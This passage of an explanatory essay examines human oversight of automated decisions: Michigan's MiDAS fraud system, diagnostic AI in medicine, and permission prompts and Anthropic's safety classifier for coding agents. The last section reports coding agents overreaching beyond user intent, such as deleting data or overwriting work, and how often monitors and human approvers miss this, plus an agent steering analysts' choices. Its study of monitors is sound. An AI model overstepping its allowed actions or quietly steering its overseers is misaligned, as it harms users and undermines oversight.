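The agency settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017 by agreeing to keep changes it had already begun to make. According to *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), trained staff would review every potential fraud case, notices would go out by post as well as email, and the agency would not collect money while an appeal was pending.

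Compensation took much longer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Three months later Michigan agreed to pay $20 million. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that a judge gave final approval in January 2024 and that about 3,200 people were to share the money. That is an average of about $6,250 each, before lawyers' fees.

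Most of the people MiDAS wrongly accused got nothing from this settlement. An earlier ruling on filing deadlines had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, as the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) explains. The state began taking Mendyk's money ten months before that date.

Mendyk, Davison and two others had sued agency supervisors and the companies involved in building MiDAS. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that the last two supervisors were immune because the agency had sent these four claimants notices and offered them appeals before it took anything, and because no earlier case clearly made this procedure unlawful (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*). The court did not decide whether the forms were good enough. The four then settled with the companies for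 $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

### Laws that require a person

Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents containing similar rules or guidance. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American programs that score the risk posed by criminal defendants or the risk of child neglect. Green found them through searches, academic articles and news reports, so the numbers below do not show how common each approach is worldwide.

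| Approach | Documents | What it asks for | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Some human involvement, or a right to ask for it afterwards | An agency can add a person who approves everything. |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | A person who can override the program | People often override it in the wrong cases. |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A person with authority and understanding who weighs all the evidence | No document defines "meaningful", and people rarely manage what it seems to require. |

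A ban on solely automated findings would have covered the 40,195 cases that MiDAS decided without human involvement, but it might not have helped Davison, because employees handled her case.

Green argues that stronger wording would not solve the problem, because most research finds that people are poor at judging when a program is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Explanations can lead people to trust a wrong answer more, and in one experiment people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes. In a field study of live facial recognition in London, police officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

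Green cites several field studies of American courts, including Stevenson and Doleac's work on Virginia, in which judges regularly departed from the advice of risk-assessment programs. Judges often detained defendants whom the programs recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so introducing the programs widened racial disparities.

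A judge may properly depart from a risk score to consider things it leaves out. The difference between Black and white defendants with equal scores is harder to defend, although their cases may differ in other ways.

Green also cites an evaluation of the child-neglect program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff could override many of the program's errors. The evidence is therefore too mixed to support a general rule that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it does support the narrower claim that a government should not assume its staff can.

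### How a reviewer can protect a bad system

Green's second argument is that requiring human review makes faulty programs look acceptable. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the accuracy of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court still let judges use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that the scores are useless if they never change a sentence, and that the court's doubts still apply if they do.

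Detroit's police department arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully but holds the chief and the software companies more responsible, because they had chosen to use the software. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, though these officers could have checked the match.

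MiDAS supports Green's first argument better than this one. The agency let the program settle most cases without human review and promised that people would check each finding only afterwards, as the remedy, so the promise was not how the agency won acceptance for the program.

### Testing the system before using it

Green proposes that governments keep the human reviewer but stop treating her as the main safeguard. Instead, the institution would have to justify the whole arrangement in advance, in two stages.

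In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the program is suitable. Some uses should be off limits however accurate the program becomes, and Green considers police facial recognition one of them. For other uses, the agency considers how much the decision needs individual judgement and how trustworthy the program is. A trustworthy program can make routine decisions mostly by itself, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that depend heavily on judgement. In cases between these two, people should decide alone unless evidence shows that the program helps them.

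If the agency wants people and the program to work together, it must also show that the combination works. Researchers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, and then run experiments with the officials who would do the job. The agency would keep monitoring the results after launch, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency cannot use the program without approval. Green's model for cities is a Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires departments to get the city council's permission to use surveillance technology.

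A test like this would probably have caught the worst faults in MiDAS. Deciding whether someone meant to deceive the state takes judgement, and the program had no way to assess intent. Running MiDAS on old cases with known weekly wages would have exposed the averaging problem. Having examiners apply the logic trees to 100 of those cases would have shown whether they noticed the problem.

The proposal has weaknesses. The agency that wrote the logic trees would also write the report, and a city council or a busy legislature might approve it routinely, with little scrutiny. Members of the public in an experiment may not behave like experienced examiners. Green's usual default, leaving the decision to people, depends on how well those people decide, and Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants do.

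### The case for reviewing individual cases

Approval in advance also cannot establish whether a particular claimant has moved house. Someone has to look at her case to find out, which is the best reply to Green's scepticism about individual review. Bauserman's evidence cleared him once the agency considered it. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions that came before them, not all of which concerned fraud. The agency explained that hearings often brought out facts it had not had.

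People who appeal are likely to have stronger cases than people who don't, so the 41% figure does not measure the agency's overall error rate. It does show that reviewers often change the result when they hear new evidence and have the authority to act on it, which is a very different job from applying a logic tree to an unanswered form.

Such a reviewer is hard to reach. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 fraud findings from the MiDAS period, or about 7%. Teddy Broe, who sued alongside Bauserman, missed his deadline because the notices had gone to an online account he no longer used, and the agency rejected his appeal as late. Green objects to rights of appeal because they leave it to the injured person to ask for help. An agency could address much of this objection by having an employee speak to each claimant before making a finding.

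Such a conversation would be valuable even if it changed few results. An accusation of fraud concerns a person's honesty, and people reasonably expect someone to hear their explanation before deciding that they lied. Crootof and colleagues call this the dignitary role. Green's tests would not measure it well, because they mainly measure whether decisions become more accurate and fairer. An agency that took both arguments seriously would test its rules on past cases before launch and still telephone the claimant.

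## Doctors working with diagnostic AI

In medicine, researchers can often check whether the doctor or the AI was right. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot on a scan was cancer, while Michigan had to reopen old cases to learn how many fraud findings its employees had got wrong. Hospitals also give doctors different roles. In one arrangement, the AI gives its answer about a patient and the doctor accepts or rejects it. In another, the hospital redesigns the whole procedure so that the AI determines which patients get more of the doctors' attention. A recent experiment on the first arrangement had poor results and a very large trial of the second had good results, but they measured different things.

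### A heart-sound AI that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Eleven were experienced physicians, 19 were residents (who practise under supervision), and 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers tested it.

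Each participant judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, with five abnormal recordings in each block. The researchers edited the AI's answers so that it was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

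Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Mitchell and colleagues recommend answering before seeing the AI's answer as a remedy for automation bias. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think a case through for themselves.

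Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last as the AI's accuracy fell. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three they did better than the AI, but worse than the judge-first group did before seeing the AI's answers. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants went along with a wrong answer about four times in ten. Anyone who had realised this could have got every recording in that block right by answering the opposite.

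After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the number rose to 18.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The judge-first group's unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so these participants had not become worse at hearing murmurs. But in the last block they gave up right answers they had reached by themselves, and only 52% of their final answers were correct, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

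This suggests that judging first failed to help participants where they most needed it, but it does not establish that judging first is harmful. The difference in how the two groups' accuracy changed over the four blocks was statistically significant, but individual scores varied so much that a gap of this size in the last block alone would appear by chance nearly one time in ten.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who disagreed with the AI doubted themselves. Their confidence in their own answers had dropped by the third block, while their trust in the AI fell significantly only by the fourth. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, and the procedure gave them no feedback on whether an answer was right. A doctor in that position has no new evidence about whether she or the AI is mistaken.

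A hospital could still use the doctors' first answers to detect a drop in the AI's accuracy. Suppose doctors working unaided are right in 80% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will agree with an AI that is 90% accurate in 74% of cases (both right in 72%, both wrong in 2%). If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, agreement drops to 56%. One doctor would hardly notice this over ten patients, but a hospital with 1,000 cases a week would see 180 more disagreements a week. Schlicker and colleagues similarly think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect a malfunction.

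The task was much simpler than a consultation because participants had no patient to examine and no blood pressure or medical history to consider. Real failures are likely to be subtler than a slide to zero, and doctors in a clinic are tired and short of time, so they might do worse than these participants. Every participant met the blocks in the same order, and the last block combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so nobody can tell which affected people more. The study found no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced physicians it could have missed a moderate one.

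### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Radiologists have the same difficulty with images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, details the results of the breast screening experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS used to illustrate automation bias. The AI's suggested category was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. These figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, because the suggestions were simulated and were wrong more often than most hospitals would accept.

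Doctors can also reject good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. Without the AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case correctly, but using it lowered their misdiagnosis rate only slightly. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks less alarming, and they kept making those errors after seeing the AI's correct diagnosis. They did read faster and more consistently with the AI.

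A hospital therefore can't solve the problem by telling doctors to trust the AI less. The radiologists would have done better to trust it less and the cardiologists to trust it more, but neither group could tell this from the AI's advice alone.

### How the Swedish screening trial worked

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could determine which scans needed the second radiologist. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

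1. **Allocation.** After a woman's mammogram, a computer assigned it at random to the AI procedure or to ordinary reading by two radiologists without AI.
2. **Scoring.** In the AI group, the program gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of scans would receive each score.
3. **Readers.** One radiologist read a scan that scored 1 to 9. Two read a scan that scored 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
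4. **Reading.** The radiologist saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10 the program had also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologist first read the scan without the marks and then turned them on.
5. **Decision.** The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests or referred the scan to a meeting of two radiologists. The instructions were to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the warning was obviously false.

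If the software failed to score a scan, as happened for 342 women in the AI group, two radiologists read it in the usual way. The program never recalled or cleared anyone, so in Baum and Laux's terms radiologists were still a gate for every result.

Lång and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the score, though this could invite automation bias, because they wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is unlikely and look harder when they know that it is likely. The marks appeared later in the reading so that radiologists could catch what they had overlooked.

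### What the trial found

The researchers planned to consider stopping the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. After 80,000 women it was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the ordinary group, so they continued. The table covers all the women in the final analysis. Its figures for cancers found, false alarms and readings come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The rest come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

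| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

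Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading, found 29% more cancers and recalled almost exactly as many healthy women. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated from the interim figures that one radiologist reading 50 scans an hour would have finished 4.6 months sooner.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, so they were the trial's main outcome. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the statistical range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that the AI procedure would not cause over 20% more interval cancers, and they succeeded. The trial did not establish that the AI reduced interval cancers, though ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced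 breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction that the AI achieved.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Because random allocation should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers to find, many of the additional ones were probably slow-growing cancers that ordinary reading would have found at a later screening, or that might never have harmed the woman. Early detection is valuable for the first kind but leads to needless treatment for the second.

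Hernström and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring on this point. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning that they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and the increase was mainly in small cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Each group had three cases of the low-grade, non-invasive kind that is most likely to be harmless.

### Why the trial did not test error-catching

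The trial compared two complete procedures that differed simultaneously in the number of readers, the risk scores, the marks and the instruction about the highest scores. It had no group in which one radiologist read without AI or in which the AI read alone. Nobody planted wrong scores to see whether radiologists would notice. The AI procedure could have found more cancers because the program drew radiologists' attention to things they overlook, even if they never corrected any of its mistakes.

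The results show that radiologists were willing to overrule the program. In the interim analysis, the program put 490 women in its highest-risk group. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. They did not recall the other 301, which helped to keep false alarms down. The interim figures do not show how many of those 301 women had cancer.

The opposite mistake, a low score for a woman who has cancer, seems harder for a radiologist to catch. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, screening found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 scans. Most of the trial's radiologists read at least 5,000 scans a year, so one who read only low-scoring scans might see a single cancer a year. Bainbridge's doubts about watching for rare events apply here, and a low score also leads the radiologist to expect no cancer.

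If this program began to fail as the heart-sound AI did, some women with cancer would get low scores and therefore less human attention. Only one radiologist would read each scan, instead of two, and would see a reassuring score beside it and, if the score was below 8, no marks on the scan. Lång and colleagues say that any hospital using such a program would need to monitor its performance. One way would be to send a random sample of low-scoring scans to a second radiologist who cannot see the score, and count the cancers that only the second radiologist finds.

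The benefit also depends on how a hospital uses the program. Hernström and colleagues compare their results with a Spanish study in which two readers had AI support for every scan. Detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose and the number of readings did not fall. In Swedish and Hungarian studies that added AI to a single reader in other ways, detection was only 4% to 5% higher than with two readers and no AI.

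The radiologists in the MASAI trial all worked at one unit in Malmö, used one AI program and one make of scanner, and were mostly very experienced. Only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. A clinic with newer staff would need to run its own trial before expecting the same results.

### What happened when colonoscopists worked without AI

Skill decay would threaten both arrangements, because a doctor who loses the ability to find disease cannot check the AI or replace it when it fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen,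 and they used it on some days but not others.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the program was introduced with those done in the three months after, on days when the program was not used. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the program. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

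If the program caused the drop, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients. But the mix of patients also changed during the study. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the data, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the earlier and later patients.

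They also had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, as would be expected if those rates had been high by luck. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind nearest to cancer) per patient did not change. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the combined rate of 25.7% was below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors with higher detection rates.

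Even if the drop is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is a short time for someone with nearly 28 years' experience, the average in this study, to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. A lapse of attention might pass after a few weeks without the AI, while a lost skill would need retraining. A trial could distinguish the two by switching the AI off for some doctors and following their detection rates.

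van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, propose another explanation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may spend their effort on other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. Their remedy is to schedule regular work with the AI off and to audit each doctor's results with and without it separately. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and ask for proper trials. The evidence since then is still thin, and it includes doctors at a single centre whose detection rates held up from 2021 to 2023.

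### A possible distortion in AI trials

Before the Polish centres had the program, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients on days when it was on and 22.4% when it was off. Both later rates were below the original one, although the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant. Anyone who compared only the two later rates would conclude that AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy exaggerated its benefit by comparing it with doctors whom the AI had already made worse.

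The same objection could apply to the Swedish trial, because the same radiologists read both groups' scans, rolling a die before each session to decide which group they would read. If working with the program had weakened their unaided reading, the ordinary group's results would have been worse, and the AI group would have looked better by comparison.

There is no sign that this happened. The ordinary group's radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, which matches the rate Lång and colleagues put on the existing programme when they planned the trial. The match does not rule out a small decline, or one that takes longer than the trial's 20 months of screening to appear.

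### When a person and an AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the survey that Wilson and colleagues cite, found that adding a person to a stronger AI tended to make the result worse, as it did in the first block of the heart-sound experiment. The survey is partly out of date because its experiments used AI systems from 2024 or earlier, which were much weaker than today's. Better AI would by itself make the problem more common.

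*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyses all 74 papers in the survey and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It finds that most gave participants little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants found out whether their decisions had been right. When the AI explained its answers, the combination tended to do better than either the human or the AI alone if participants had this feedback, and worse than the better of the two if they did not.

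These comparisons are between different experiments, so something other than feedback could explain the differences. But they do suggest why explanations have disappointed so often. An explanation can make an answer sound convincing whether it is right or wrong, and a doctor needs to see some outcomes before she can tell which it is.

The Swedish radiologists had some of this feedback, because every woman they recalled had further tests. Hernström and colleagues think it may have increased the radiologists' trust in the program, and the AI group's lead in cancers found did grow from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial. But radiologists get no prompt test result for the women they clear. If one of these women has an interval cancer, another doctor may diagnose it a year or more later, and the hospital would have to trace it back to the original scan and its AI score before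 anyone could learn from the mistake.

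## Programmers approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is a program that carries out software tasks by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. The programmer can find some of its mistakes later in the code, but others, such as deleting a database or sending a password to an outside server, do damage as soon as the command runs. Many agents therefore ask permission before acting. A programmer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of these requests a day while thinking about something else, whereas a radiologist gives one considered opinion on each scan.

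### Commands, plans and interruptions

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. In manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit a file, run a command or use the network, according to the documentation page *permission modes*. She sees the proposed command and can refuse it, allow it, or allow it and tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind.

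In plan mode, the agent investigates the problem and writes a plan, and normally it cannot edit the programmer's code until she approves. She can send the plan back with changes. If she approves it, she chooses whether to review each edit herself or leave that to an automated check.

The programmer's third option is to let the agent work and interrupt it when it goes wrong. This makes her a switch that can stop the agent, rather than the gate she is when it needs her approval for commands or plans. She gets no prompt when she should interrupt, and a destructive command may finish before she notices it.

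These controls give her different information. A plan to "remove old test data" may sound right, while the command that carries it out deletes a folder another team still uses. She could catch this when asked to approve the command, if she recognised the folder's name. But if the whole approach is wrong, she will see that more easily in the plan than in 40 separate commands.

### The 97% and the 39%

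Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published five months earlier in March 2026, reported a 93% approval rate for prompts. The company attributes the high approval rate largely to approval fatigue, with many users clicking through by reflex.

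Approval fatigue may well be the reason, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it. If ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%, which is more than real users approve. A reviewer who approves 97% rejects 30 requests. Those 30 could be all ten dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones, or they could be picked at random, in which case they would include any dangerous ones less than a third of the time. Telling these two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

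The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. Programmers who ask for a plan have already decided to think about the approach, and rejecting one can just mean asking for a revision. The 39% figure is evidence that people are willing to disagree with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they find them a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point skipped permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

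Even an alert reader can also find the prompts hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and found that problems with human review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a user who approves a short command that runs a script also approves whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

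### A test with dangerous commands

To find out how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and each encountered one clearly dangerous command. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Anthropic reports that 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

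Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in coding so far, although Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

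Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some testers may not have understood the commands. They were also working on someone else's project and had nothing to lose, so programmers protecting their own code might do better. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

### How the classifier decides

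The classifier is a second AI model that stands in for the human approver in what Anthropic calls auto mode. In the version Anthropic described in March, reading files and editing them within the project needed no check. For other actions, the classifier worked in four steps:

1. It received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse could not influence it.
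2. A fast first pass flagged anything doubtful. By itself, this pass would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions.
3. A slower second pass reasoned about the flagged actions and cleared most of the false alarms.
4. If the classifier blocked an action, the agent looked for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stopped and a person took over.

Anthropic tested this version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second sample is small, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

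The false-alarm figure matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Among the 1,000 imaginary requests, a classifier with a 0.4% false-alarm rate and the 89% detection rate from the later test would stop about nine of the ten dangerous commands and four harmless ones. It would therefore approve nearly 99% of requests, a higher rate than the users', so a high approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is inattentive.

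In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent might overwrite the record of earlier work. The user knows whether she meant to allow that, but the testers had less of this knowledge than programmers have about their own projects, so the experiment may understate what a person can contribute.

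### Adding a person to the classifier

A company might hope to catch nearly everything by using both reviewers. Anthropic's counts are enough to calculate how often both reviewers caught the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

At these rates, testers would catch 1.4 of the ten dangerous commands in the imaginary 1,000, and the classifier would catch 8.9. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply their miss rates, because adding the catches double-counts commands that both caught and gives 10.3 out of ten. The testers missed 86.4% and the classifier 11%, so together they should miss about 9.5% and catch nine of the ten.

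That calculation assumes that the classifier's and testers' errors are independent, so a tester is as likely to catch a command the classifier missed as any other. If so, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, but they caught six. The commands the classifier missed were mostly hard for people too, so together the classifier and testers caught 943 commands instead of the expected 953.

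Adding the testers therefore raised the number of commands caught by less than 1%, even though they had to answer every prompt. A reviewer with an equally low catch rate could add more if her mistakes differed from the classifier's. This might be true of a programmer who knows what she asked for, but Anthropic's experiment did not test that.

### The new default and Anthropic's interest in it

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it unless they agreed to switch. By late November, Anthropic listed auto mode as the default on every plan for terminal and code-editor sessions in newer versions, except for organisations using its settings for protected health data.

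Anthropic sells the agent, built the classifier and published the comparison between the classifier and people, and it benefits if customers leave the agent running. In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories on the company's website, Vorwerck (2026) reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. These customers may already have differed from others, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean better software.

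Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the experiment. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review and found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the company also advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If they do, manual sessions will include more of the work in which serious harm is possible.

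At the software company Gusto, the classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. At the false-alarm rate from March, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. A count of blocks, like a count of approvals, does not show which were correct.

The company has also published results that do not help it sell auto mode. In March, Anthropic called the 17% miss rate "the honest number" and said that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. Marketing alone is unlikely to explain the large gap in the experiment, but outside researchers should repeat the test with programmers working on their own code, and count false alarms as well as catches.

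### What experienced users do

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to a February 2026 Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Newer users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. At the time, Claude Code required approval of each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users learning to change the settings.

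This finding could mean that experienced users watch for trouble instead of checking each step. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, but once they turn the prompts off, they can stop it only by interrupting. They could therefore interrupt more often without paying closer attention.

Programmers also interrupt for reasons other than danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, about half because it had changed more than they asked, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Experienced users may be better at steering an agent without being better at catching a destructive command.

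### Fewer, larger decisions

One response to approval fatigue is to have people approve plans, set limits in advance or review finished work instead of approving each command. Feng and colleagues' "approver" would then face fewer requests, each with more at stake. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, supports this, arguing that plans and previews of changes give a reviewer the most information. The most common prompt, a bare one-line command, gives very little.

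Some programmers already work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a company developing self-driving technology, who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests to review in the morning. An engineer at Gusto uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says. Anthropic chose these stories to promote its product, so they show that the arrangement is possible but not how often it goes wrong.

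Larger decisions can also be hard to make well. More than half of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed found it difficult to review large changes or changes to several files, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code were about as likely as the others to often approve at least one type of agent action without looking closely (61% compared with 67%, a difference that was not statistically significant).

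In a randomised trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 professional analysts studied data with a coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour each time. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

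The trial shows that people can make a few important decisions, remember most of them accurately and still leave much of the judgement to the agent. This is a problem for a company that wants approval of a plan to be an independent check. The trial does not show that analysts would approve a dangerous plan, because both options were reasonable and agreeing with the agent was not an error.

Rules set in advance also did poorly in one experiment. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach by the agent than either approving each action or having a model review the actions. But participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached, so asking them each time was not reliable either.

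### Supporting attention and skill

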